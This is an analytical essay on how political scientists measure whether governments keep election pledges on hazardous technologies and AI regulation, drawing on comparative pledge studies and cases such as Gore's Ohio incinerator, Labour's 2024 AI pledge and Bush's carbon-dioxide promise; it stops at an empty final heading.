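# Whether governments keep their pre-election safety promises on hazardous technologies and AI

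## Safety promises made before elections and how their keeping is judged

Before elections, parties and candidates often promise to study a technology that worries voters before it goes ahead, to shut it down, to pass a law on it, or to leave a ban in place. In 1992 Al Gore, then the Democratic candidate for vice president of the United States, made such a promise about a hazardous-waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio. Other politicians have made promises about nuclear power, nuclear waste and fracking (extracting oil and gas by breaking rock with high-pressure fluid). In 2024 the British Labour Party promised to regulate the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models.

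Since at least the 1960s, political scientists have studied whether politicians keep their election promises, mostly without any special interest in safety. The work rests on a simple model of democracy in which candidates tell voters what they will do, voters choose, and the winners then do it. The model only works if someone can tell afterwards whether the winners did what they promised. This is harder than it looks, because people who argue over whether a promise was broken often disagree about what the politician promised in the first place, and evidence about later events cannot settle that.

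A promise is any public statement by a party or candidate about what they will do in office. A pledge is a promise specific enough that an outsider can later check whether the government kept it, and many promises are not that specific.

### How researchers identify and score pledges

The standard method comes from a group of political scientists who compared 12 countries. An earlier version of *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, by Thomson, Royed and colleagues, covered 18,743 pledges from 54 election campaigns. The published version (Royed, Thomson and colleagues, 2017) covered more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns. Researchers in different countries had previously used their own definitions, so the group agreed on a common one and recoded the older data to fit. *Party Mandates and Democracy* (Naurin, Royed and Thomson, 2019) continued this work at book length.

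In the first of the method's two steps, a coder picks out the pledges in a party's manifesto. A pledge must commit the party to one specific action or outcome, and it must be testable, meaning that someone could gather evidence and argue that the action or outcome did or did not happen. Firm language matters less than these criteria. Statements that use "we support" or "we favor" count if the party backs the action unequivocally. "We will ensure that our government shows respect for families" does not count, despite the firm "we will", because nobody could say what would show it to be false.

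The coder then checks each pledge against laws, ministerial decrees, budget figures and secondary sources, and scores it as fully, partially or not fulfilled. For Italy and Spain the group had only two categories, "not fulfilled" and "at least partially fulfilled", so its main statistical analysis combines full and partial fulfilment for every country. A government that promised a strict law and passed a weak one can therefore be counted the same way as a government that did everything it promised.

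Coders agree moderately on the first step, identifying which statements are pledges. Nine researchers separately marked up part of the Conservative Party of Canada's 2008 manifesto. Between them they found 99 pledges, and the average pair of coders agreed on 74 percent of these. The measure is strict because a statement that only one coder marked still counts toward the 99 and lowers every pair's score. Tests within single countries gave higher figures, from 80 percent in Ireland to 94 percent in Sweden.

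Agreement was much better on the second step. Seven researchers scored the same 40 pledges, five from each of eight countries, and any two of them gave the same score 93 percent of the time on average. But the researcher responsible for each country had already collected the evidence and given everyone the same file. The 93 percent therefore measures how consistently trained people judge the same documents, not whether they would have found the same ones. In a disputed case, finding the documents may be most of the work of judging a pledge.

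In his doctoral thesis, Mueller re-examined the Canadian exercise and found that the nine experts had disagreed on 50 of the 138 statements in the text. He then gave the same statements to 90 paid online workers, who had to read the scholars' instructions and pass a test first. The workers identified almost twice as many pledges as the experts had. Mueller notes that these workers are not a representative sample of voters. In *When Is A Pledge A Pledge?*, however, Krishnarajan and Jensen (2021) used representative samples totalling about 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Denmark. They similarly found that respondents treated a statement as a promise if it seemed sincere and realistic, whether or not anyone could check it.

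This gap matters a good deal for safety promises. A vague reassurance about a dangerous plant may be what residents remember, but the statistics will never count it as kept or broken. *Narrow but underdetermined*, a critique that draws on a real coding project, argues that even the narrow definition is harder to apply than it appears, because the words of a pledge often do not settle what the party committed itself to. The method is still usable, and nobody has offered a better one for comparing countries, but a fulfilment rate quoted to the nearest percent is less certain than it looks.

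### Four kinds of safety promise

Researchers who compare countries sort pledges by whether they would change the status quo and, for some countries, by type, such as tax cuts or new spending. For hazardous technologies, it is more useful to sort pledges by what the politician offered to do, because that determines what an observer has to check.

Some promises are to investigate a facility before permitting it. According to Salon's *The town that haunts Al Gore* (2000), Gore declared in December 1992 that the new administration would not issue the Ohio incinerator a permit for its test burn, a trial run, until it had answers to all questions about compliance with state and federal law. To judge whether such a promise was kept, an observer needs to know whether the answers came before the permit. A government could keep the promise fully and still let the plant open.

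A promise to investigate a hazardous plant before deciding its future is easily retold as a promise to close it. The Los Angeles Times' *Gore's Position on Ohio Waste Site Questioned* described Gore as having promised to "shut down" the incinerator. A promise to stop or close something is judged much more bluntly, by whether the plant still runs. Anyone who applies that test to a promise to investigate first will call it broken even if the government holds a flawless inquiry that clears the plant. Closure promises are also hard to judge when the closing date falls after the next election, because observers can then check only whether the government has put the date into law.

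Ministers who have promised a law can truthfully claim progress when they consult on it, draft a bill, introduce it, get it through the legislature or bring it into force. The scorer should decide in advance which of these steps counts as keeping the promise, or the standard will become whichever step the government reached.

Finally, a party may promise to keep an existing restriction, which researchers call a status quo pledge. Thomson and colleagues left these out of their main models because governments keep nearly nine in ten of them and can often do so by doing nothing. Experts also disagree about whether they count as pledges. In 2008, the Canadian Conservatives promised to reaffirm an existing ban on bulk water transfers. Mueller's figures show that five of nine experts called this a pledge, compared with 92 percent of lay coders. Such a promise is kept if the restriction is still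 in force, and no weaker, on the last day of the term. This is a meaningful test, particularly when an industry wants the ban lifted, but preserving a ban is different from creating one against resistance, and counting the two together makes a government's record look better than it is.

### Delay, dilution, reversal and lapse

Promises rated "not fulfilled" can have failed in several quite different ways, and much of the dispute over whether business pressure or honest difficulty explains a failure depends on which kind of failure occurred.

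Delay means that the government has not yet acted but could still do so within its term. In Britain, it is easily mistaken for abandonment when journalists check the King's Speech and find a promised bill missing. Ministers write the speech to set out the government's plans for new laws, and the monarch reads it at the opening of a session of Parliament. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, notes that ministers may later introduce bills that they left out of the speech. A bill's absence is therefore weak evidence of abandonment in a government's first year and much stronger evidence in its last.

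A delayed promise lapses if it is still unfulfilled when the government's term ends, even if no minister ever decided against it. Most British bills cannot carry over from one parliament to the next, so an unfinished bill is usually lost when an election comes.

A government dilutes a promise when it replaces the promised measure with a weaker one on the same subject. Whether a diluted promise should be scored "partial" depends on what the politician promised. If a party promised a law covering ten substances and passed one covering six, "partial" is fair. If it promised a law and delivered a voluntary code, the score should be "not fulfilled", even though the government did something, because it had promised a legally binding measure.

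A reversal is a decision in office that contradicts the promise, such as granting a permit the candidate had pledged to refuse. It is the easiest kind of failure to notice and to assign a date to. No single decision marks a lapse, so a politician under pressure from both sides has strong reason to prefer one.

Fulfilment here means what a government does during its term, while durability means whether a policy stays in force once adopted. A government that promises to ban a technology and does so in its second year is counted as having fully kept its promise, even if its successor lifts the ban eighteen months later. Thomson and colleagues set out to measure only fulfilment, so their figures don't measure durability. This matters little for tax rates, which each new parliament expects to set afresh, but more for a nuclear waste site, which has to stay safe for far longer than any parliament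 sits.

### Three wordings put to the test

One sentence in *Kickstart economic growth*, a chapter of the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto, deals with AI safety. Labour promised to ensure that AI is developed and used safely by "introducing binding regulation on the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models and by banning the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. A coder has to judge each part of this sentence separately. The aim of safe development is rhetoric, like a statement of respect for families. The deepfake ban is a separate pledge, and keeping it does not count towards keeping the pledge on regulation. That pledge is for binding regulation, which means legal duties backed by penalties.

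That passes the test, because anyone can check at the end of the parliament whether such duties exist. The wording is still imprecise. Labour named no firm, and the law firm Akin Gump noted on the day of publication, in *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024), that nobody had confirmed which companies would fall into the group. Labour also gave no deadline, so the only natural one is the next general election. And "introducing" regulation could mean putting a bill before Parliament or bringing a law into force. A reasonable scale would give full marks for a law in force that binds the leading developers and a partial score for one that reaches only some of them. A bill that stalls halfway might also earn a partial score. A voluntary agreement would get nothing, however well it worked. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, had made statements that are easier to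 score. According to Transformer, he said Labour would put the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests such models, on a statutory footing and legally require the leading laboratories to release their safety data.

Thirteen days after the election, the new government worded its promise differently, undertaking in *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. Unlike the preceding sentence, on employment rights, the sentence on AI has no named bill in brackets after it. Reuters reported that the government had "stopped short of proposing any specific laws".

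This wording is a borderline case, and two careful coders could disagree about whether it counts as a promise. The stronger argument is that it does not, because the rule requires unequivocal support and the wording is hedged. Ministers said only that they would seek legislation, which a consultation or a few meetings would satisfy, and the word "appropriate" leaves them free to conclude that no legislation is appropriate. The argument for counting it is that soft verbs do not disqualify a statement and that a law placing requirements on developers can be checked. It is more sensible to score the government against its manifesto sentence and to treat the speech as a clue to whether the government still stood by that commitment.

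While campaigning in Weirton, West Virginia, on July 19, 1992, Gore told people who lived near the incinerator, "We'll be on your side for a change." This did not meet the researchers' standard for a pledge, because no document could show whether an administration had been on somebody's side. But it was a promise by the standard that Krishnarajan and Jensen found among voters, since it sounded sincere and seemed within a vice president's power to keep. Alonzo Spencer, a retired steelworker from the area, told Salon years later that people there "certainly thought that he would intervene". Both judgements are right, and a fair verdict on Gore has to rest on the firmer statement he made in December.

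### Promises made after the vote, and promises that outlive a leader

On a strict view, the December statement on the WTI incinerator was not an election promise, because it came too late to win votes. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News' *Al Gore Takes On the WTI Incinerator* (1992), a newsletter dated December 9, placed the announcement on the Monday of that week, a month after the election and six weeks before Gore took office. Down To Earth's *Incinerator in Ohio ignites controversy* (1993) likewise reports that the administration took its position "even before assuming office".

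Gore's statement should still count, even though he made it after the election. He was telling the public what he would do with power he did not yet hold, and residents had as much reason to rely on it as on anything said in July. If anything, it is a stricter test of good faith, because he had less to gain from bluffing once people had voted. But because of its date, the statement cannot prove that he misled voters, and it should not be compared with the published fulfilment rates, which researchers calculate from election programmes. New statements of intent made after a politician takes office, such as the King's Speech, are government policy.

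The other problem arises when a governing party changes its leader between elections. The British government's website now lists the 2024 speech under "the 2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government", so the AI promise has already outlasted the prime minister who campaigned on it. Comparative researchers have in effect resolved this by treating a party's time in office between two elections as one government, even if its leader changes. Thomson and colleagues do this in their list of British cases for Labour from 1974 to 1979, when James Callaghan replaced Harold Wilson, and for the Conservatives from 1987 to 1992, when John Major replaced Margaret Thatcher.

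The pledge belongs to the party and stays in force until the next general election, even if the party changes its leader. A new leader who openly drops the pledge reverses it on the party's behalf, and one who never mentions it again lets it lapse. The new leader may argue that priorities have changed, but acting on them depends on a parliamentary majority that was elected on the old manifesto.

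## The view that governments keep most of their promises

Researchers who check pledges one at a time find that governing parties carry out more than half of them, and in some countries far more. Most people nevertheless believe that politicians break their promises. Thomson and colleagues cite a survey that asked people in 33 countries whether members of parliament try to keep their election promises. In 31 of those countries, more respondents disagreed than agreed.

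This finding supports mandate theory, the view in political science that a party carries out most of the programme on which it won, partly because it wanted those policies anyway and partly because it will need the same voters' support at the next election. If parties usually behave this way, one elected on a promise to regulate a dangerous technology will probably do so, and a broken safety promise is an exception that needs a special explanation.

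### The record in twelve countries

The best evidence for this view is the 12-country comparison by Thomson and colleagues. The accepted manuscript covers 18,743 pledges, of which the most relevant here are the 8,547 made by parties that entered government. The rest came from parties that ended up in opposition.

| Pledges by governing parties | At least partly fulfilled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 countries | 5,044 of 8,547 | 59% |
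| Britain, single-party majority governments | 494 of 575 | 86% |
| Sweden, single-party minority governments | 112 of 129 | 87% |
| Sweden, majority coalition | 92 of 135 | 68% |
| Pledges to keep the status quo, all countries | 671 of 755 | 89% |

The published version covers a few more campaigns and has much the same results. In their summary, Thomson and colleagues report that governing parties at least partly fulfilled a clear majority of their pledges, and that the US president's party averaged over 60 percent. The Conversation's *Do politicians break their promises once in government?* gives the published British figure as over 85 percent.

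Pledges to maintain the status quo raise the overall average slightly. Without them, governing parties at least partly fulfilled 4,373 of 7,792 pledges, or 56 percent. That rate is a better starting point for judging whether a government will keep a promise to pass a new safety law, while the 89 percent rate for status quo pledges is more relevant to a promise to leave a ban in place.

The share of pledges kept also varies widely between parties. Matthieß (2020), in *Retrospective pledge voting*, added France and New Zealand to data from the same project. The British Conservatives kept more than 90 percent of their pledges between 1987 and 1992, while Austria's Freedom Party, which entered a coalition after the 1999 election, kept 24 percent. The average is therefore a poor guide to how many promises a particular government keeps.

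### Why parties that govern alone do better

A party that governs alone holds the prime minister's office and every ministry, and it can send a bill to parliament without a partner's consent. Coalition parties first have to bargain over a joint programme, which they usually write down in a coalition agreement. A pledge left out of the agreement is less likely to become policy.

Thomson and colleagues measure the difference in odds, meaning the chance that a party fulfils a pledge divided by the chance that it doesn't. They controlled for other influences, such as economic growth and how long the government lasted. Compared with a party governing alone with a majority, a party in a majority coalition had 0.34 times the odds of fulfilling a pledge, and a party in a minority coalition had 0.28 times the odds. These ratios mean that the odds were 66 and 72 percent lower. (The manuscript's text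 has 76 percent for majority coalitions, which does not match its own table and looks like a slip.)

If a party governing alone has an 80 percent chance of fulfilling a pledge, or odds of four to one, these odds ratios imply that the same pledge would have about a 58 percent chance under a majority coalition and a 53 percent chance under a minority coalition.

Within coalitions, the prime minister's party had 85 percent higher odds of fulfilling a pledge than its partners. The odds roughly doubled if another coalition party had made the same or a similar pledge. But Thomson and colleagues found no clear benefit from holding the relevant ministry, so a green party should not expect control of the environment ministry alone to get its programme through.

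Single-party governments without a majority in parliament were about as good at keeping their promises as those with one. Most of these minority governments belonged to large parties near the political centre, which other parties found hard to outvote. Canada's Liberal minority government, elected in 2004, lasted just over a year but at least partly fulfilled 72 percent of its pledges.

The odds of fulfilling a pledge also rose by 33 to 44 percent, depending on the model, with each extra year in office, and by about 12 percent with each extra percentage point of average economic growth. Parties that had never governed had only about half the odds of parties that were already in office when they made their pledges.

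The Irish Green Party faced almost all of these obstacles between 2007 and 2011. It was a junior partner in a three-party coalition, it had never been in government before, and the Irish economy collapsed soon after it took office. It kept 23 percent of its pledges, the lowest share in Matthieß's data. That figure covers all of the party's pledges, not just environmental ones, and a small party of any kind would probably have struggled in its place, so it doesn't show that environmental promises in particular tend to fail.

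The advantage of governing alone is a little less certain than it appears from the odds ratios. Countries that usually have single-party governments may differ from the others in many ways, so Thomson and colleagues also compared governments only with others in the same country. The gap remained in a simple version of this test, but it was no longer statistically significant once they added further controls, including which party held the prime minister's office. They suggest that this may be because the data contain too little variation within countries, or because the advantage actually comes from holding the prime minister's office, which a party governing alone always does.

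The United States fits the pattern less well. Thomson and colleagues classed its governments as single-party ones, but the odds that a president's party fulfilled a pledge were more than 60 percent lower than in the other systems. A likely reason is that a president has to get each law through a Congress that the other party often controls. But the United States is the only presidential system in the data, so the figure could reflect something else about American politics.

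By these standards, the British Labour Party was in about the best possible position to keep its promises when it won an outright majority in 2024. But the manuscript's British cases end in 1997, and whether the same rates apply a generation later is a matter of judgement.

### What a party loses by breaking a promise

Parties have some reasons to keep promises even if voters forget them. Party leaders need the support of factions within the party, and a faction that wants a policy will often try to get it written into the manifesto. If the leaders later drop the policy, they risk losing that faction's support. This should make them more likely to keep a safety promise that a committed group fought for, but not one that an adviser added late in the campaign.

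Mandate theory also depends on voters caring whether parties keep their promises, and Matthieß looked for signs that they do in 69 elections between 1977 and 2015. Voters might reward a party for doing what they wanted, or because a kept promise suggests that they can trust its next manifesto. Matthieß doesn't try to separate these two explanations.

Governing parties lost about five percentage points of the vote on average from one election to the next, but parties that had kept more of their pledges lost less. Each additional percentage point of pledges fulfilled was worth an estimated 0.15 points of the vote, after controlling for the party's previous vote share and distance from the political centre, and for unemployment and inflation. At that rate, a party that had fulfilled 90 percent of its pledges would do about 4.5 points better than one that had fulfilled 60 percent, a difference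 almost as large as the average loss.

This is decent evidence, but it doesn't prove that voters were reacting to pledges. A well-organised government may both keep its promises and please voters for other reasons. Matthieß also expected a stronger effect where voters can easily see who is responsible, such as under a single-party majority government, but found no sign of this. Earlier single-country studies of individual economic pledges found no effect on votes, although laboratory experiments did find one.

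Even if the estimate is right, the lost votes give a party very little reason to keep any one promise. The British governments in the manuscript made about 115 pledges each. Matthieß's figure implies that a government that breaks one more of them will lose a little over a tenth of a percentage point of the vote. Voters do not treat all pledges alike, and a party can lose much more than this by breaking a famous promise. But a promise about an incinerator matters enormously to the people who live beside it and hardly at all to most other voters, so a national party may lose few votes by breaking it.

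Experiments give a better idea of how people react to individual promises. Naurin, Soroka and Markwat (2019), in *Asymmetric Accountability*, showed real election pledges to respondents in two online surveys, of 13,000 and 10,000 people. Broken pledges often affected people's view of the government more than fulfilled ones did. Fulfilling a pledge could even reduce support, since many voters had opposed the policy in the first place. *Pledge-based accountability*, a dissertation, likewise finds that voters do not reward or punish governments for pledges in any straightforward way.

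Whether a government keeps its pledges also seems to affect some people's trust in it. *Do Election Pledges Matter?* describes an experiment that questioned 841 people twice. Kept pledges raised trust and broken ones lowered it, but only among people who were already satisfied with the government or who thought keeping pledges was important.

Overall, voters seem to punish the broken promises they notice and care about. If they punish a broken promise more than they reward a kept one, a government that no longer wants to keep a safety pledge does best to let it lapse without visibly breaking it.

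### Counting a minor pledge the same as a major one

The fulfilment rates give every promise the same weight. A government could keep 90 small promises, break the 10 that decided the election, and still score 90 percent.

Mellon and colleagues (2021), in *Which Promises Actually Matter?*, tried to correct for this with the British Conservatives' 2017 manifesto. They used a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between packages of randomly combined items, to estimate how much each promise mattered to the public. When they weighted the promises by importance, the Conservatives' score fell by 21 percentage points.

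That is a big correction, but the 2017 government was unusual. It had no majority, lasted only two and a half years, and ended before Britain left the European Union. A government that had delivered its central promise would presumably have lost less from the weighting. Taking the full 21 points off the older British rate of 86 percent leaves about 65 percent. This is only a rough guess, because the two figures come from different governments, but it suggests the mandate view could still be mostly right after a correction this large.

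Counting partial fulfilment as success is a more serious problem for safety promises. Half of a promised tax cut still gives people half the money, but a safety law that exempts the most dangerous plants may prevent hardly any accidents. Thomson and colleagues' main conclusions about coalitions held up when they separated full from partial fulfilment. But the 59 percent figure combines the two, so it doesn't show how often parties delivered only part of what they had promised.

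Some pledges would also have come true whoever won. In Germany, 45 percent of opposition parties' pledges were at least partly fulfilled. In some cases the winners had promised the same thing, and in others any government would probably have done it. A governing party's fulfilment rate includes such pledges, so it overstates how much difference the promises made. A pledge to impose costs on a powerful industry is less likely to be fulfilled regardless of who wins.

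Parties might also get high scores by promising only what is easy. Thomson and colleagues have a good reply to this. If parties limited their promises to what they could deliver, those that expected to enter coalitions or face a weak economy would promise less, and would then keep their promises as often as other parties. In fact, they keep them less often. Parties also make some promises they have little hope of keeping. The US Republican Party, for example, regularly promised a constitutional amendment to ban abortion, which needed far larger majorities than it could expect. But this reply only shows that parties don't adjust their promises perfectly, and most of the pledges in the data could still be fairly easy to keep.

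### Rates for environmental promises

Researchers haven't counted safety promises separately. The data for the Netherlands, Spain and one Irish government cover only social and economic policy, so a promise about a nuclear plant might not appear in them. Thomson and colleagues sorted some of the pledges into types, such as tax cuts, but these types don't help identify safety promises. The book by Naurin and colleagues has a chapter on each of the 12 countries but none on a particular policy area.

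The closest substitute is research on environmental promises, most of it from the United States. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Campaign Promises?* (Ringquist and Dasse, 2004) compared the answers that candidates for Congress gave to a 1996 questionnaire with how the winners voted on environmental issues over the next two years. Members voted as they had promised 73 percent of the time.

The 73 percent looks better than the 56 percent for pledges of change, but the two numbers measure different things. A member of Congress keeps a promise by voting as promised, even if the bill fails, whereas governments in the 12-country data had to produce the policy. Members of Congress also went against what they had told voters on more than one vote in four. Ringquist, Neshkova and Aamidor (2013) wanted to know why American environmental policy is weaker than the public would like. In *Campaign Promises, Democratic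 Governance, and Environmental Policy in the U.S. Congress*, they describe legislators as routinely defecting from their promises.

A tally of Barack Obama's environmental promises gives more direct evidence of what a government did. Adair (2011), in *A scorecard on Obama's environmental promises*, listed 58 promises for the fact-checking site PolitiFact a little over two years into his presidency. PolitiFact had rated 16 as kept, eight as compromises and only two as broken. Three had stalled, and the other 29 were still in progress.

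Obama had at least partly kept 24 of 58 promises, or 41 percent. Those 24 were 92 percent of the 26 promises on which PolitiFact had reached a final verdict. Neither percentage is much use as a fulfilment rate, because the first counts unfinished work as failure and the second leaves out the promises that were taking longest, which are probably the harder ones. Several of the kept promises were to increase funding, and a government can spend more on the environment without forcing any company to change what it does.

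Promises about hazardous technologies may also depend on more than one level of government, a problem that tax promises mostly avoid. *Do regional governments fulfill fewer election promises than national governments?* compares parties in Quebec with Canadian federal parties and finds that the Quebec parties fulfil a smaller share of their pledges, partly because they have to share legal powers and money with the federal government. The study isn't about hazards, but several levels of government are often involved in decisions about waste sites and power plants, and a party that wins an election at one level may find that another has the final say.

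No published study appears to give a fulfilment rate for promises about hazardous technologies, so the general rates are the best starting estimate. They rule out the popular belief that election promises mean nothing. They are much weaker evidence about promises that a rich industry opposes, because governments could break most of those while barely changing an average over thousands of pledges. Cambridge University Press' *Promises Made, Promises Kept?* (2026) gives the example of German leaders who announced a rapid green transition but could not deliver it because of limits on government debt, a jump in energy prices and industry lobbying.

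## The view that business pressure undoes safety promises

Many campaigners believe that governments regularly drop promises that a rich industry dislikes, and some well-known work in economics and political science supports them. On this view, a candidate can easily promise to regulate a dangerous plant during a campaign, but keeping the promise becomes harder in office because the firms that would have to pay for the regulation can now lobby the person who decides.

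If business pressure undoes safety promises, promises that cost a well-organised industry money should fail more often than others, and they should tend to fail after the industry has objected. Business doesn't have to prevail in every case for the view to be right. The evidence comes from broader studies and individual cases.

### Why firms have the advantage after an election

Suppose a candidate promises to make ten power companies fit safety equipment that costs each of them $100 million and is worth $20 to each of 100 million households. The public would gain $2 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion, so on these invented figures the promise is worth keeping. But each company has good reason to spend several million dollars fighting it, while no household has much reason to spend an afternoon defending a $20 benefit.

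The economist George Stigler based *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) on this imbalance between concentrated and diffuse interests. Voters choose between candidates on many issues at once, so they have little reason to learn about any single rule. An industry knows what the rule would cost it and can offer politicians votes and money. Stigler concluded that industries usually get the regulation they want. His theory doesn't predict that business always opposes regulation. Many of his examples were rules that firms had sought, such as licences that keep newcomers out of a trade, and one industry may want a rule because it will hurt another.

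In Stigler's account, firms have to lobby for what they get. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business would hold a "privileged position" even if it never lobbied. In a market economy, a government can forbid firms to do things but can't order them to invest or hire. Voters blame politicians when jobs disappear, so ministers try to keep firms confident without being asked. Political scientists call this the structural power of business, the influence firms have because governments depend on their investment, jobs and expertise.

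Expertise is especially important for hazardous technologies. The company that runs a plant usually knows better than any ministry what a new filter would cost and how long it would take to fit. A minister with a one-line promise and dozens of other subjects to deal with may have to ask the industry whether the promise is feasible.

Lindblom's argument is hard to test, because a minister who gives way before anyone lobbies leaves no record of having done so. It also seems to predict more business victories than actually occurred. In 1970, Congress passed a strong Clean Air Act and a workplace safety law despite considerable business opposition. David Vogel's *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) traces how American business lost political ground from the mid-1960s and recovered it in the later 1970s. Governments depended on private investment throughout that period, so that dependence alone can't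 explain why business lost at some times and won at others.

Firms that operate across borders can also threaten to leave. Schneider and Thomson (2023) argue in *Globalization and Promissory Representation* that economic integration gives such firms more power over governments. In an earlier version of the article, they give the example of the French Socialists, who won the 1981 election on promises of nationalisation and redistribution and then turned to policies that suited international financiers. However, the Socialists did nationalise several banks and industrial groups before they changed course in 1983, so they fulfilled part of their programme but did not sustain it.

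A firm's threat to leave is only as credible as its ability to move. A chemical company can build its next factory abroad, but an incinerator or a power station has to stay fairly close to its customers. The owners of such plants can instead warn of closures, shortages and higher bills.

Firms have most of these advantages during a campaign too, but voters pay more attention then. Pepper Culpepper, another political scientist, studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated corporate takeovers. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he argued that managers usually got the rules they wanted while the public ignored the subject, which he called quiet politics, and did much worse once voters began to care about it. Safety promises tend to become quiet politics after the election, when the work passes to officials, consultations and drafting committees. Few reporters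 follow these, but trade associations routinely take part in them.

### Broken promises in open economies

Schneider and Thomson tested part of this argument using the 12-country data that Thomson had helped collect. The fullest version is "Globalization and Broken Promises", a chapter of their book *Promises Made, Promises Kept?*, which Cambridge University Press published online on May 29, 2026.

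The study covered 7,770 promises in 81 election programmes, all from parties that went on to serve in one of 57 governments formed between the 1970s and the 2010s. For each programme, the researchers calculated the share of promises that the party at least partly fulfilled and compared it with the country's score on the KOF index of economic globalization, which combines flows of trade and investment with legal barriers such as tariffs. Scores ranged from 40 to 91 and averaged about 74. The statistical model controlled for lasting differences between countries and for other known influences, including coalitions, economic growth and how long the government lasted.

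A rise of one standard deviation on the index, or about 12 points, was associated with a 38 percent fall in the odds that a party fulfilled a promise. In the model, a party's chance of keeping a promise is 81 percent in a country that scores about 50 and 50 percent in one that scores about 85. A rise of slightly more than two standard deviations would be associated with a drop as large as the one that the earlier 12-country study found for governing in a majority coalition.

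The effect was clear for parties on the left but not statistically significant among the more right-wing parties, which accounted for 44 of the 81 programmes. This fits the business-pressure view, since parties on the left more often promise regulation that firms oppose. The result suggests that a safety promise is most at risk when a centre-left party makes it in a country that trades a lot.

Schneider and Thomson also separated actual flows of trade and money from legal openness. Only the flows had a statistically significant link with broken promises, although legal openness had a weaker effect in their earlier analysis of individual promises. They take this as a sign that globalization works mainly by strengthening firms and investors.

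That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because nobody measured lobbying. A country with large trade flows is also more exposed to foreign recessions, so the index can't show whether a minister gave in to exporters or ran out of money. Schneider and Thomson tested for economic uncertainty and found no effect, but their measure counted how often words such as "uncertain" appeared in country reports, and they accept that a better measure might give a different result. Promise keeping also showed no downward trend over decades in which globalization rose steadily. Schneider and Thomson attribute this to the many other influences on fulfilment, which may be right, but 81 programmes are few for separating those influences.

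A separate analysis of 178 programmes found that parties in more exposed countries made about as many promises as parties elsewhere. Those in exposed countries may not foresee the obstacles, or they may expect voters to overlook some failures.

To see how this pressure works in practice, Schneider and Thomson examined the British Conservatives' 2010 promise to cut net migration below 100,000 a year. The government tried seriously to keep the promise but failed. Business opposition was one reason, but so were economic uncertainty and European Union law, which let citizens of other member states move to Britain regardless of what employers wanted. A centre-right party can therefore face the same obstacles, and business pressure can be hard to separate from the others even in a well-studied case.

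### Letters to the Dutch coalition negotiators

Most lobbying happens in private, so researchers can rarely compare what lobbyists asked for with what they got. The 2017 Dutch election gave them a chance to do so. Forming a four-party government took 225 days, and for the first time the public could read the letters lobbyists had sent to the informateur, who chairs the coalition talks.

In *Lobbying during government formations*, Romeijn studied letters from 775 organisations and other advocates. Using rules adapted from research on election pledges, he identified about 1,200 specific requests and checked each against the negotiating parties' manifestos and the final coalition agreement. The weeks after an election are a natural time to look for influence, because research by Heath Brown, which Romeijn cites, found that American groups spent more on lobbying between a presidential election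 and the inauguration than in the periods before or after.

The lobbyists' success depended mostly on whether a negotiating party had already backed their request in its manifesto. If at least one had, the request had a 64 percent chance of at least partial success, compared with 23 percent if none had. Only 30 requests for a change in policy succeeded without any party's prior support. That is fewer than the 23 percent figure would suggest, probably in part because the model counts a joint request once for every organisation that signed it. Advocates with privileged access, such as a meeting with the informateur, did not do significantly better than others.

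Business did have an advantage with one party, the VVD, a right-wing liberal party that supplied the prime minister. When a request matched the VVD's position, its chance of success rose by just over 50 percentage points if it came from business and by only 12 points if it came from anyone else. When a request matched the Christian Democrats' position, its chance rose by about 40 points whether or not it came from business, even though that party had even closer historical ties to the main employers' organisation. Romeijn suggests that the VVD listened to business because the party had campaigned for business votes.

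He concludes that lobbyists had limited influence and most likely did not stop parties from carrying out their election promises. This counts against the business-pressure view, though less than it first appears to. About 94 percent of the requests asked for something to change, but requests to keep things as they were had a much better chance of success. A company that wants a safety promise dropped is making the second kind of request, because it needs the coalition agreement to leave the promise out. Firms may also have shaped the manifestos before the election, in which case some of the influence credited to parties came from firms. The Dutch results are good evidence that lobbyists seldom get new policies into a government's programme, but weaker evidence about whether they can keep a promised policy out.

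### Bush's pledge on carbon dioxide

The best-documented case of a promise that failed after business objected is George W. Bush's pledge to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. On September 29, 2000, Bush, then the Republican candidate for president, presented his energy policy at a car parts warehouse in Saginaw, Michigan, according to Salon's *Running on Reagan* (2000). He said that "we will require all power plants to meet clean air standards" (Los Angeles Times, 2001), and he listed carbon dioxide among the four pollutants this was meant to reduce within a reasonable time.

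The politics of limiting carbon dioxide are similar to those of limiting pollution from incinerators, though carbon dioxide doesn't poison the neighbours as a badly run incinerator might. A few industries would pay for a limit that would benefit everyone.

Some of Bush's defenders denied that he had made the promise. In *George W. Bush CO2 policy statement* (2001), a letter to Oil & Gas Journal, Gerald Westbrook pointed out that Bush had literally promised only to make plants meet clean air standards. These did not cover carbon dioxide, so Westbrook thought its appearance in the list was a speechwriter's mistake. He added that Bush had stumbled over the words and, according to a newspaper report, had asked an adviser afterwards, "What was that CO2 line?"

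Westbrook has a point about the grammar, but the rest of the evidence is against him. According to EHS Today's *Bush Backs Off Campaign Pledge on Pollution*, the campaign promised "mandatory reduction targets" for four pollutants, including carbon dioxide. Environmental Defense Fund's *Environmental Defense Praises, Criticizes Bush Energy Proposal* records that, on the day of the speech, a leading environmental group praised the plan as a call for mandatory cuts in all four. Bush's spokesman later told reporters that carbon dioxide "should not have been included in our campaign document", conceding that it was there. The pledge had no figure or deadline, but an observer could still check whether Bush had sought a legal limit.

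If Bush really was surprised by his own speech, he can't have been deeply committed to the idea. The Center for Public Integrity (2003), a non-profit news organisation, traced the pledge to a Texas law on old power plants that he had accepted as governor, and to private lobbying by environmentalists. It also reported that Kenneth Lay, the head of Enron and one of Bush's main donors, had helped nudge him towards it. Enron sold natural gas, which emits less carbon dioxide than coal, and hoped to profit from trading carbon dioxide permits. Business pressure therefore helped bring about the promise as well as break it.

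### From the inauguration to the reversal

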